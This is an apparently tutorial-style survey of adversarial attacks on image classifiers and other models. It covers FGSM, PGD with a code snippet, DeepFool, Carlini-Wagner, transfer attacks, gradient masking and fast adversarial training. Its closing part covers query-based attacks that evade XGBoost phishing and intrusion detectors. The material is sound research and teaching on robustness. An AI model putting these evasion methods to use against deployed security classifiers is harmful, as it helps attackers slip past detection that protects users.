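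Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) designed a cleaner test in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Their artificial task gives the network several pieces of evidence for each of k classes and asks which class has the largest total. The network has no nonlinearity. One matrix maps the input to m numbers, and a second maps those numbers to the output. Because the right answer depends only on the totals, they could recalculate it after every perturbation and count only errors where the true label had not changed.

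When m is smaller than k, the class directions overlap and attacks succeed. A multi-step attack found perturbations almost parallel to those predicted from the overlaps (cosine similarity 0.92 to 0.97). When m equals k, the network learned class directions at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Both networks are equally linear, so linearity cannot explain the difference. Together with Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white images, this result is the clearest evidence that a linear model is vulnerable only if its weights respond to things they should not.

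The same experiments may explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the input features were independent, networks with different random starts arranged their directions differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. Strong correlations among the inputs forced every network into nearly the same arrangement, and 98 per cent transferred. Goodfellow and colleagues had already attributed transfer to similar weights. Stevinson and colleagues add a reason why the weights would be similar, and describe their work as a refinement of the linear hypothesis.

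Stevinson and colleagues had more mixed results on images. They trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. They measured how well the overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's effects on the scores of classes other than the original and the target. With a layer 2 units wide, the correlation was 0.89, but accuracy on clean images was 58.7 per cent. With 10 units, one for each class, accuracy was 89.3 per cent and the correlation fell to 0.16. So in the more accurate network, overlaps in the last layer explain little of how an attack works. Earlier layers may contain interference that this method cannot detect. The researchers claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

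*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this work with the fragile features of 2019. It proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features, leaving fewer to store and so less overlap. In its experiments, adversarially trained models consistently dropped more features than normally trained ones. The dropped features had more interference on average than the remaining ones, which tended to form the opposed pairs at which Gorton and Lewis had seen vulnerability dip. If this is right, losing fragile features causes some of the fall in superposition that Gorton and Lewis measured in robust networks, and a feature may be fragile partly because of how the network stores it.

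## How far can a single gradient step fall short of the worst case?

Sotoudeh and Thakur found that a network's gradient changes a great deal along the line from an image to its FGSM example. The faster the gradient changes, the further FGSM's single step can fall short of the worst perturbation within the budget.

### The error of the linear approximation

Suppose the gradient changes at a rate of at most β, so that for every allowed δ

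‖∇J(x + δ) − ∇J(x)‖₂ ≤ β‖δ‖₂

The linear approximation assumes that the loss keeps rising at its initial rate, g·δ, all the way from x to x + δ. After a fraction t of the way, the gradient differs from g by at most βt‖δ‖₂, so the rate differs from g·δ by at most βt‖δ‖₂². The average of t between 0 and 1 is one half, which gives

|J(x + δ) − J(x) − g·δ| ≤ (β/2)‖δ‖₂² ≤ (β/2)dε²

The last step uses the inequality ‖δ‖₂² ≤ d‖δ‖∞². FGSM's predicted gain is ε‖g‖₁, so its true gain is at least ε‖g‖₁ − (β/2)dε². This is positive, and the step is sure to raise the loss, if

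ε < 2‖g‖₁/(βd)

With a larger budget, the loss may rise or fall. No perturbation within the budget can raise the loss by more than ε‖g‖₁ + (β/2)dε², so the loss FGSM reaches is at most βdε² below the maximum.

Since ‖g‖₁/d is the average size of a derivative, the guarantee covers budgets up to twice that average divided by β. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that ‖g‖₁ grows only in proportion to √d in an untrained network, so this average shrinks as images get larger. If β stays the same, the largest budget the guarantee covers shrinks too.

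These bounds are conservative for the logistic regression with weights (2, −1, 0.5, −3). The second derivative of the logistic loss is at most 1/4, so β is at most ‖w‖₂²/4, or 3.56. At ε = 0.1 the linear approximation could be wrong by up to 0.071, and the actual error was 0.052. The bounds guarantee a higher loss only for budgets below 0.355, although FGSM raises the loss on this model at every budget. They also allow the loss under FGSM to fall short of the worst case by up to 0.14, but FGSM finds the best perturbation. The bounds are conservative here because they allow for curvature that reduces the attacker's gain, while this model's curvature increases it.

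For ReLU networks, the gradient jumps at the border between two linear regions, so no finite β exists. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, get round this by expanding the loss in the class scores z instead of the input. Cross-entropy is smooth in the scores whatever the network looks like, and they prove that

J(x + δ) ≤ J(x) + v·Δz + ¼‖Δz‖₂²

where Δz is the change in the scores and v is the gradient of J with respect to them. When the toy classifier's scores went from (0.8, 0.2) to (−0.2, 0.6), its loss rose to 1.17, and this bound gives 1.22. An attacker gains little from it, because finding Δz means running the model on the changed input, which gives the loss anyway. You and Lee use it as a training objective.

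### When the step overshoots

Take a single input value and suppose that moving it by δ changes the loss by

2δ − 10δ²

The slope at δ = 0 is 2. With ε = 0.3, FGSM moves to δ = 0.3, where the change is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, so the attack has made the model more confident in the right answer. Here β is 20, so the guarantee ends at ε = 0.2, where FGSM's gain reaches zero.

Now suppose the attacker takes steps of 0.05 and recomputes the slope after each one. At 0.05 the slope is 1, so the attacker continues to 0.1, where the slope is 0 and the attack stops. The loss has risen by 0.1, the most that any δ can achieve. This step size happens to land exactly on the peak. Steps of 0.04 would reach 0.08 and then alternate between 0.12 and 0.08, but the loss at both points is within 0.004 of the maximum.

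FGSM has two faults here. It always spends the full budget, and it reads the gradient only once. In one dimension, trying some shorter steps in the same direction would have been enough, at the price of a forward pass for each. With two input values, that may not help. Suppose the loss changes by

0.01(δ₁ + δ₂) − 5δ₁δ₂

and ε = 0.1. Both derivatives at the start are 0.01, so FGSM moves to (0.1, 0.1) and lowers the loss by 0.048. The best perturbation, (0.1, −0.1), raises it by 0.05. Shortening the FGSM step gains at most 0.00002, because the whole direction is wrong. The shortfall of 0.098 is also close to the limit βdε², which is 0.1 for this function, so no much better general bound is possible.

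### Many small steps

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, proposed the basic iterative method, which applies FGSM repeatedly with a small step α:

1. Start at x₀ = x.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image xₙ and move every value by α in the direction of its sign.
3. Clip every value to within ε of the original x and to the legal pixel range.
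4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

They used steps of one grey level and, for a budget of ε grey levels, took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps. At ε = 16 that is 20 steps, four more than the minimum needed to reach the edge of the allowed set.

In the example with two input values, however, the basic iterative method also fails. With α = 0.01, it moves from x to x + (0.01, 0.01), where both derivatives are negative, so it moves back and alternates between these two points forever. A random starting point avoids this. At (0.03, −0.05), for instance, the derivatives have signs + and −, and the steps lead directly to (0.1, −0.1).

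Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made random starts part of projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack begins at a random point in the allowed set and, after each step, projects the result back to the nearest point of the set. For an ℓ∞ budget the projection is the same clipping as before. The attacker can also run PGD from several starting points and keep the result with the highest loss. With the `fgsm` function from the earlier code, one run is

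```python
def pgd(model, x, y, eps, step, n):
    xa = (x + torch.empty_like(x).uniform_(-eps, eps)).clamp(0, 1)
    for _ in range(n):
        xa = fgsm(model, xa, y, step)
        xa = torch.min(torch.max(xa, x - eps), x + eps)
    return xa
```

Starting from `xa = x` instead turns it into the basic iterative method. Misprints are common in the published formulas, so two details are worth checking. The gradient should be taken at the current point, but Mądry and colleagues print it at x, which would repeat the FGSM direction at every step. The projection should be centred on the original image, but You and Lee print it around the current one, which would let the perturbation grow without limit.

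Small steps do not guarantee finding the worst case either, since the loss may have many peaks. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different peaks, about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, but the losses at those peaks were very similar. They conjecture that no attack using only gradients will find a much higher loss than PGD does, though they accept that isolated higher peaks may exist. Some of the perturbations they found had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, so the linear approximation would have predicted that they lower the loss.

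### FGSM and PGD on the same models

Mądry and colleagues attacked the same CIFAR-10 networks with both methods at a budget of 8 grey levels. The table gives accuracy.

| Network and training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Narrow, trained on PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
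| Wide, trained on PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The wide ordinary network's accuracy under FGSM is nine times its accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. For the networks trained on PGD examples, accuracy under FGSM is 8 to 10 percentage points higher than under PGD. This fits Sotoudeh and Thakur's finding that robust networks are closer to linear.

Mądry and colleagues also tried a single FGSM step from a slightly randomised starting point. This lowered the accuracy of the ordinarily trained wide network from 32.7 to 25.1 per cent but raised its PGD-trained counterpart's from 56.1 to 60.3 per cent. A plausible reason is that the random move helps the attacker escape a misleading gradient but wastes part of the perturbation budget when the gradient was already reliable.

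On MNIST with ε = 0.3, a network trained on PGD examples was 95.6 per cent accurate under FGSM and 93.2 per cent accurate under a single 40-step PGD run. Accuracy fell to 89.3 per cent when PGD ran for 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. That attack used 2,000 gradients per image and caused well over twice as many errors as FGSM, which used one.

The gap can also vanish. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) applied FGSM and PGD to a logistic regression and a small neural network at three budgets. On the logistic regression, the two attacks gave identical results to four decimal places of AUC, a measure of how well a model's scores separate two classes. The derivation predicts this, since FGSM is exact for logistic regression. On the small network at the largest budget, FGSM succeeded on 18.58 per cent of inputs and PGD on 18.64 per cent.

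Large recent models look more like the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) compares DeiT, a standard vision transformer, with a design that chooses which parts of an image to process. On a tinted 100-class version of ImageNet, the models' accuracy ranged from 24.4 to 33.0 per cent under FGSM but only from 0.6 to 9.4 per cent under PGD. The model with the lowest accuracy under FGSM did slightly better under PGD than four of the others, so FGSM accuracy can be misleading even for comparing the robustness of two models.

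### ImageNet and the size of the budget

If an attack always found the worst perturbation, a model's accuracy could never rise with the budget, because a larger allowed set contains every smaller one. If accuracy does rise, the attack has missed the worst case. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) contains an example. The table shows the accuracy of ordinarily trained Inception v3 networks on 50,000 ImageNet images. The least-likely-class attacks are targeted at the label to which the network gives the lowest probability.

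| Budget, grey levels | Least likely class, one step | Least likely class, many steps | Basic iterative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.8% | 23.3% | 31.4% |
| 4 | 27.2% | 5.5% | 28.1% |
| 8 | 27.2% | 1.8% | 26.4% |
| 16 | 29.5% | 0.7% | 25.9% |

The one-step results come from a slightly longer training run than the others, but the networks are almost equally accurate on clean images (78.4 and 78.3 per cent). Accuracy under the one-step attack rises by 2.3 points between 8 and 16 grey levels, far more than chance would produce with 50,000 images. The larger step must have overshot some adversarial examples that the smaller one reached. With many steps towards the same label, accuracy keeps falling, almost to zero.

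FGSM gains little from a larger budget. Kurakin and colleagues report an error rate of 63 to 69 per cent for budgets from 2 to 32 grey levels. In their work on physical examples, they tested budgets up to 128 and found that accuracy stayed roughly level up to 32, then slowly fell to almost zero. By then the perturbation had made the pictures unrecognisable to people as well, so many of these late successes are weak evidence about the model. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets FGSM failed to fool a network on some images, even with a very large ε.

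Kurakin and colleagues compared three attacks on one network, using 1,000 images and a budget of 16. The error rate was 65 per cent under FGSM, 78 per cent under the basic iterative method and 100 per cent, after rounding, under the many-step attack that targets the least likely class. Nearly all the images on which the basic iterative method failed therefore had adversarial examples within the same budget. Repeating the step helps a great deal, but the choice of loss can matter as much as the number of steps. As in the three-class example, a loss that rewards any error may lead the attack towards a class it cannot reach.

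### Searching for the smallest change

Other attacks look for the smallest change that alters the label, as Szegedy and colleagues did. Dong and colleagues point out that running such an attack once per image gives a model's accuracy at every budget, whereas a fixed-budget attack needs a separate search over ε for each image. With FGSM, this search can go wrong because the attack may succeed at one budget and fail at a larger one. If the label in the one-dimensional example changes when the loss has risen by 0.05, FGSM succeeds for budgets between about 0.03 and 0.17 and fails at 0.3.

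DeepFool, the attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed, looks for the nearest decision boundary. For two classes, let f be a function whose sign gives the label. DeepFool linearises f at the current point xₙ and takes the shortest ℓ2 step to where the linear approximation is zero:

r = −f(xₙ) ∇f(xₙ) / ‖∇f(xₙ)‖₂²

DeepFool repeats this until the label changes, then enlarges the total perturbation by 2 per cent to make sure it crosses the boundary. The length of each step depends on the estimated distance to the boundary, so DeepFool has neither of FGSM's faults. One step is exact on a linear classifier. The logistic regression above has a score of 0.45, so the distance to the boundary is 0.45/‖w‖₂, or 0.119.

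With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary with each wrong class k as |z_k − z_y| divided by the ℓ2 norm of the gradient of z_k − z_y. It then steps towards the nearest boundary. In the earlier three-class example, the boundary with class B is 1 away from x = 0 and the boundary with class C is 0.75 away, so DeepFool steps towards C, whereas FGSM mistakenly stepped towards B.

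DeepFool can still return a perturbation that is larger than necessary. Suppose f(x) = 1 − x² and the input is 0.5. The boundary is at 1, but the first step goes to 1.25, where the label has already changed, so the search ends. The result is therefore an upper bound on the smallest distance to the boundary.

On two CIFAR-10 networks, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 2.3 and 3.0 per cent of the image's ℓ2 norm, compared with 12 and 13 per cent for FGSM. On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's averaged 0.19 per cent and FGSM's 4.7 per cent, about 25 times as large. DeepFool took four to ten times as long as FGSM in most of these tests. The comparison puts FGSM at a disadvantage in two ways. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one ε for the whole dataset, large enough to fool the network on 90 per cent of images, so FGSM perturbed the easier images more than necessary. They also measured perturbations in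 the ℓ2 norm, for which a step along the sign of the gradient is not optimal even on a linear model.

Carlini and Wagner returned to the penalty method of 2013 and changed the function that represents success. For a target label t, their ℓ2 attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x') = max( max over i ≠ t of z_i(x') − z_t(x'), −κ )

With κ = 0, f is the amount by which the score of the target t trails the highest other score, and it stays at 0 once t has caught up. After that, the optimiser can only improve the result by shrinking δ. Cross-entropy, in contrast, keeps falling as t's probability rises, even after the attack has succeeded. A positive κ makes the attack continue until t's score leads by κ. The changed image is written as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, and the optimiser searches over w, which can take any value.

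Carlini and Wagner use Adam, a gradient method that adapts its step sizes, and look for the smallest c that still produces the target label. When they compared possible functions f, they allowed 20 values of c and 10,000 gradient steps for each. On MNIST, with random targets, the average ℓ2 distance was 3.47 with the function above and 4.35 with cross-entropy. A function based on the target's probability succeeded only 55 per cent of the time, because its gradient is almost zero when that probability is tiny. They also suggest starting from several random points near the image to avoid poor local minima.

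The attack computes up to 200,000 gradients per image, while FGSM, which they describe as designed to be fast rather than optimal, computes only one.

### Do one-step examples transfer better?

An attacker who uses a substitute model wants the examples made on it to fool a different model. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that one-step methods are best for this purpose. They made examples on one Inception v3 network and tested them on another that differed only in its random initialization. The table shows the second network's error rate at a budget of 16 grey levels.

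| Images counted | FGSM | Basic iterative | Least likely class, many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that fooled the first network | 56% | 46% | 13% |
| All attacked images | 52% | 51% | 32% |

FGSM's advantage over the basic iterative method almost disappears when the comparison includes every attacked image, not only those that fooled the first network. Counting only successes favours FGSM because it fools the first network less often, and the images on which it succeeds are probably easier for any model to get wrong. A gap remains on a stricter measure, which counts an error only if the correct label is not among the network's five most probable. By that measure, the error rates on all attacked images are 28 per cent for FGSM and 17 per cent for the basic iterative method.

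Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit, adapting to details of the network used to compute them that other networks do not share. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) adds that a single step underfits, so it transfers well but often fails on the model used to compute it. An experiment in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) supports this explanation. As the number of steps rose from 1 to 10, the plain iterative attack gradually became less successful against other models, while a version with momentum, which combines each new gradient with the previous ones, stayed effective.

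Results on CIFAR-10 show the opposite. Mądry and colleagues made examples on one ordinary narrow network and tested them on an independently initialised copy. The copy's accuracy was 32.9 per cent on FGSM examples and 6.6 per cent on PGD examples. An attacker without the target's parameters could thus do better with PGD than a white-box attacker with FGSM, which left accuracy at 27.5 per cent. When the target was a PGD-trained network, its accuracy was almost the same on both kinds of example (77.1 per cent for FGSM and 78.1 for PGD). Kurakin and colleagues also used two networks of the same design, so similarity between source and target cannot explain the disagreement. The two studies used different datasets, random starts and step sizes, and no experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

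Later work on ImageNet suggests that poor transfer comes from the plain iterative attack rather than from iteration itself. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example* (2023) again found that FGSM examples transfer better than plain iterative ones with four or more steps, and suggests that gradients near the original image are the most useful for transfer. But *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021), which used momentum and random changes to the input, reports that going from 10 to 50 steps raised success on undefended models by 6.9 per cent on average.

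In *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022), attack success rates generally kept rising up to 400 steps. For targeted examples that had to transfer from a ResNet-50 to an Inception v3, the success rate of the strongest combination of techniques rose from 1.4 per cent after 10 steps to 19.6 per cent after 400. The plain iterative attack never exceeded 0.2 per cent.

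Kurakin and colleagues also inferred that poor transfer gives a model some indirect protection against black-box attackers who use iterative methods. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) disputes a similar conclusion about models trained on one-step examples, reporting that perturbations made on an undefended model often fool these models.

A single step has one more advantage when the altered image is printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed them with a phone and classified the photographs. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, FGSM examples survived this process best, and examples from the many-step attack that aims for the class the model considers least likely survived it worst. Kurakin and colleagues had noted that iterative methods use much finer perturbations, and a printer and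 a phone camera are most likely to lose fine detail.

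## Why can a model resist the one-step attack and still be easy to fool?

FGSM is cheap enough to run at every training step, and Goodfellow and colleagues used it that way in 2014. Their training loss was

½ J(x, y) + ½ J(x + ε sign(g), y)

so the network had to classify each digit correctly both before and after the attack. The program computed every attack against the current version of the network. On MNIST, this cut a maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. It also helped on ordinary digits, where the error rate of a network with 1,600 units per layer fell from 1.14 per cent to an average of 0.78 over five runs.

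Goodfellow and colleagues then trained two networks on images with random noise of the same size added. The first network's training images had every pixel randomly shifted up or down by ε, and its error rate on FGSM examples was 86.2 per cent. The second was trained with noise spread evenly between −ε and ε, and its error rate was 90.4 per cent. For random noise, g·δ is zero on average, so a noisy image is hardly more difficult to classify than a clean one and the network learns little from it.

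Retraining cut the network's error on FGSM examples made with its own gradient to 17.9 per cent, but that figure underestimates its worst-case error. FGSM examples made for the original network fooled the retrained one slightly more often, 19.6 per cent of the time, and an attacker who knows the retrained network could submit those too.

### Perturbations that give away the label

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on FGSM examples from ImageNet and found that the attack made the network more accurate. The table compares this network with one that they trained and tested on the one-step attack towards the least likely class, with budgets in grey levels.

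| Attack in training and testing | No attack | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Least likely class, one step | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

Kurakin and colleagues call the effect in the first row label leaking. FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation can reveal that label. The logistic regression on 3s and 7s is the simplest case, because FGSM added one fixed pattern to every 3 and its negative to every 7. A second model that had learned to recognise the pattern could use the pattern's sign to tell a 3 from a 7, even if the handwriting was illegible. A deep network's perturbations vary from image to image, but they believe that those from a single step are still predictable enough for a network to learn to recognise.

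They count a label as leaked if the model correctly classifies the adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies the one made without it. By this count, the MNIST network from 2014 leaked 79 labels in 10,000 at ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused far more errors than the leak prevented.

The effect disappears if the attack does not use the true label or takes many steps. For testing, Kurakin and colleagues suggest replacing the true label with the model's own prediction. Training with the predicted label did not work well, however. A network trained that way had an accuracy of 40 to 43 per cent under FGSM, compared with 37 to 41 per cent for one with no adversarial training. Training with a random class or the least likely class worked much better.

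A network with no leak can still seem far more robust than it is. The next table shows the accuracy of networks trained on the one-step least-likely-class attack.

| Attack | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely class, one step | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Least likely class, many steps | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

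Against the basic iterative method, these networks were slightly less accurate than ordinary ones, which classified 25.9 per cent of images correctly when each pixel could change by up to 16 grey levels.

### Gradients that point the wrong way

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* offers an explanation. One-step training requires a low loss at a single point, x + ε sign(g). A network can achieve this by having a low loss throughout the allowed set, as intended, or by having a loss that bends sharply near x, so that g points towards a harmless spot. Both solutions satisfy the training objective equally well, but with the second, which researchers call gradient masking, the harmful perturbations still exist.

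A small ripple in the loss is enough. Suppose that moving one input value by δ changes the loss by

2δ − 0.1 sin(30δ)

The first term is the overall trend, and the second is a ripple that never adds or subtracts more than 0.1. But at δ = 0 the ripple has a slope of −3, which outweighs the trend's slope of 2. With ε = 0.3, FGSM therefore moves to −0.3 and lowers the loss by 0.56, although moving to 0.3 would have raised it by 0.56. The slope is negative only within about 0.03 of x and in two other narrow bands, so an attacker who first jumps to a random point in the allowed set would find the right direction 72 per cent of the time.

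*Ensemble Adversarial Training* turns this idea into an attack. The attack uses half of the budget to move every pixel up or down at random, then the other half to take a gradient-sign step from the new point. The table shows error rates on 10,000 ImageNet images at a budget of 16/256. All the attacks aim for the least likely class.

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Inception v3 trained on one-step examples |
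|---|---|---|
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, made on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random step, then gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The one-step attack fools an ordinary network much more often when it uses that network's own gradient than when it uses another network's, but it fools an adversarially trained network more often with another network's gradient. Taking a random step before the gradient step raises the trained network's error rate from 26.6 to 64.8 per cent, more than taking two gradient steps does, so the gradient at the original image was a worse guide than a random direction.

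Two further measurements support this reading. The one-step attack reached 19 per cent of an iterative attack's loss on the ordinary network, but only 7 per cent on the trained network. (The paper describes the attack as getting "within 19%" of the optimum, but it treats the lower number as worse, so the figure must be a share.) The average cosine similarity between the one-step and multi-step perturbations also fell, from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradient's average length grew from 0.10 to 0.17, so the gradient had not simply vanished.

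Masking probably arises when an update happens to weaken the attack, the next training examples are easy as a result, and nothing in the loss pushes the network back. Training does not optimize for masking directly because, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted, the sign function has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so a parameter update cannot account for how the attack will change in response.

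If the problem is that a network influences the attacks it trains on, training on examples from other networks should help. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* therefore added examples made on fixed, previously trained models. For the larger of its two architectures, Inception ResNet v2, the highest error rate across 20 transferred attacks fell from 34.5 to 27.0 per cent. But attackers with access to the parameters could still fool these networks about as often as before by starting with a random step, so the method protects mainly against attackers who rely on transfer.

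### The collapse during training

A random first step makes the attack stronger, so it might also make one-step training work. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* tried this on MNIST, but the trained network was over 90 per cent accurate under the randomised attack and only 18.0 per cent accurate under 20 steps of PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, got much better results on CIFAR-10 with a different random start. They drew each entry of δ uniformly between −ε and ε, added a gradient-sign step of size α, and clipped the result to the budget.

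The table shows their results for ε = 8/255. The PGD attack used 50 steps from each of 10 starting points.

| Training | No attack | Under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| Same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8 |
| Random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
| Random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| Random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
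| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

When Wong and colleagues gave PGD training the same modern speed-ups as FGSM training with a random start, it did 4.6 points better than their best one-step model, though it took more than five times as long. Their claim that the two methods are equally effective is true only if one compares their one-step result of 46.06 per cent with the 45.8 per cent that Mądry and colleagues reported for PGD training in 2017, with a different architecture and a weaker attack.

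The two zeros in the table are examples of what Wong and colleagues called catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes one such collapse on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM training. For about the first 22 epochs (passes through the training data), the network really was becoming robust. The average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so the single step was nearly as effective as a multi-step attack.

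Then, around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD suddenly dropped from 40.1 to 0.0 per cent, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5 to 86.7 per cent. That 86.7 per cent is about as high as the accuracy on clean images that Wong and colleagues measured for their collapsed models, so FGSM had almost stopped fooling the model. Anyone tracking only accuracy under FGSM would have thought that training had greatly improved the model's robustness.

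To see what had changed, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how constant the gradient is inside the allowed set. Their measure, gradient alignment, is

E[ cos( ∇J(x), ∇J(x + η) ) ]

where η is a random perturbation within the budget. It equals 1 if the loss is linear throughout the set, in which case FGSM is exact, and is near 0 if the two gradients are typically at right angles. In the ripple example, each gradient is a single number, so the cosine is 1 when the two slopes have the same sign and −1 when they differ. The average is −0.44. For the CIFAR-10 network, gradient alignment fell sharply at the moment of the collapse.

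Small networks can fail this way too. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced the failure in a network with one convolutional layer and a few filters, and found that even one filter can make such a network strongly nonlinear near its inputs.

### Why does a random start help?

Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start exposes the network to more varied perturbations. Plain FGSM produces only corners of the allowed set, where every entry of δ is ε or −ε, while a random start also produces points inside it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether those inside points matter by moving every PGD perturbation to a corner before training on it. The resulting network was 50.64 per cent accurate under attack, compared with 50.48 per cent for ordinary PGD training, so perturbations from inside the set are not necessary.

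They argue that a random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter. If the random start has already moved a pixel up and the gradient step moves it down, part of the budget goes unused. They prove that the average ℓ2 length is at most

√d · √( −α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3 )

and that this bound is nearly exact for inputs with many values. At α = 1.25ε, it is 0.89 times the length of an FGSM perturbation. The error bound for the linear approximation depends on the squared length, so it falls by about a fifth.

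The formula also explains the second zero in Wong and colleagues' table. A step of 16/255 is 2ε, enough to move any pixel from one edge of its range to the other. Every perturbation then ends at a corner and has the full FGSM length, so the random start no longer shortens it.

If the length of the perturbation is what matters, plain FGSM with a smaller step should work just as well as FGSM with a random start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks with α = 7/255 and no random start, stopping before any collapse. Accuracy under PGD was 45.35 per cent, compared with 45.60 per cent with random starts and 36.35 per cent with the full step of 8/255.

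*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes a different explanation, that random starts let training recover after a collapse. Its supporting experiment left out random starts but ran PGD training for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network collapsed and recovered several times but ended up robust. With random starts alone, training collapsed after about 15,000 batches. The two explanations are compatible, because shorter perturbations could delay a collapse and random starts could help reverse one.

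A random start does not remove the cause of the collapse on either account. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that it delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, it raised the largest budget at which one-step training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was zero. Stopping training early avoids the drop to zero, but at 16/255 a network trained with random starts and early stopping reached 22.24 per cent, compared with 30.65 per cent for PGD training.

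### Keeping the gradient steady

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss that grows as gradient alignment falls. This discourages the network from curving its loss sharply near x, even when the curvature would defeat FGSM. In their comparison, GradAlign was the only fast method that avoided the collapse at larger budgets, and the networks it trained were nearly as robust as those trained with 10 steps of PGD. The penalty contains input gradients, so training has to differentiate through a gradient, which takes extra computation.

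You and Lee survey the many remedies proposed since. Some adapt the step size, and others penalise curvature with less computation than GradAlign. The method in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* stores perturbations from earlier epochs and starts the next attack from them, so each step builds on previous ones. N-FGSM (2022) adds stronger noise than Wong and colleagues used and leaves out the clipping. According to You and Lee, this prevents the collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that random starts help by shortening the perturbation, since stronger noise without clipping should lengthen it.

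A 2025 method by You and Lee keeps the attack unchanged and replaces the training loss with their quadratic upper bound. The bound contains the loss on the clean image, a term that is roughly g·δ (the increase the linear approximation predicts), and a term that penalises any large change in the class scores, whether or not it raises the loss. Because the bound is pessimistic, You and Lee also tried a schedule that starts with the bound and steadily shifts weight to the ordinary adversarial loss. They report that the method made several existing fast methods more robust and the loss smoother.

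The bound applies only to the δ that the attack supplies. If the one-step attack has stopped finding harmful perturbations, we can learn little from a low bound about the ones it missed. The penalty on score changes may make this less likely, but PGD is still needed to confirm the result.

### Models without a useful gradient

Gradient attacks can miss the perturbations that fool some models, even if those models had no adversarial training. A decision tree, for example, compares one input value at a time with a threshold and then returns a fixed score. Suppose a tree gives a web page a phishing score of 0.9 if an input value x is above 0.5 and 0.2 otherwise. At x = 0.6, finite differences with a step of 0.01 give an estimated slope of zero, because the score is 0.9 on both sides. But lowering x by 0.11 would drop the score to 0.2.

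In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) tested this on XGBoost, which adds up the scores of many decision trees. They compared ZOO, Chen and colleagues' finite-difference attack, with two attacks that do not need finite-difference estimates. HopSkipJump searches along the decision boundary using only the model's predicted labels. The Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that raise the loss. The table gives accuracy averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature.

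| Data | No attack | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing web addresses | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| Network traffic (UNSW-NB15) | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| Encrypted traffic (HIKARI-2021) | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

On the phishing data, ZOO had almost no effect, and increasing the number of steps from 20 to 200 did not change the result. The Square Attack was far more effective with 150 queries per example, whereas ZOO used 980 for each budget.

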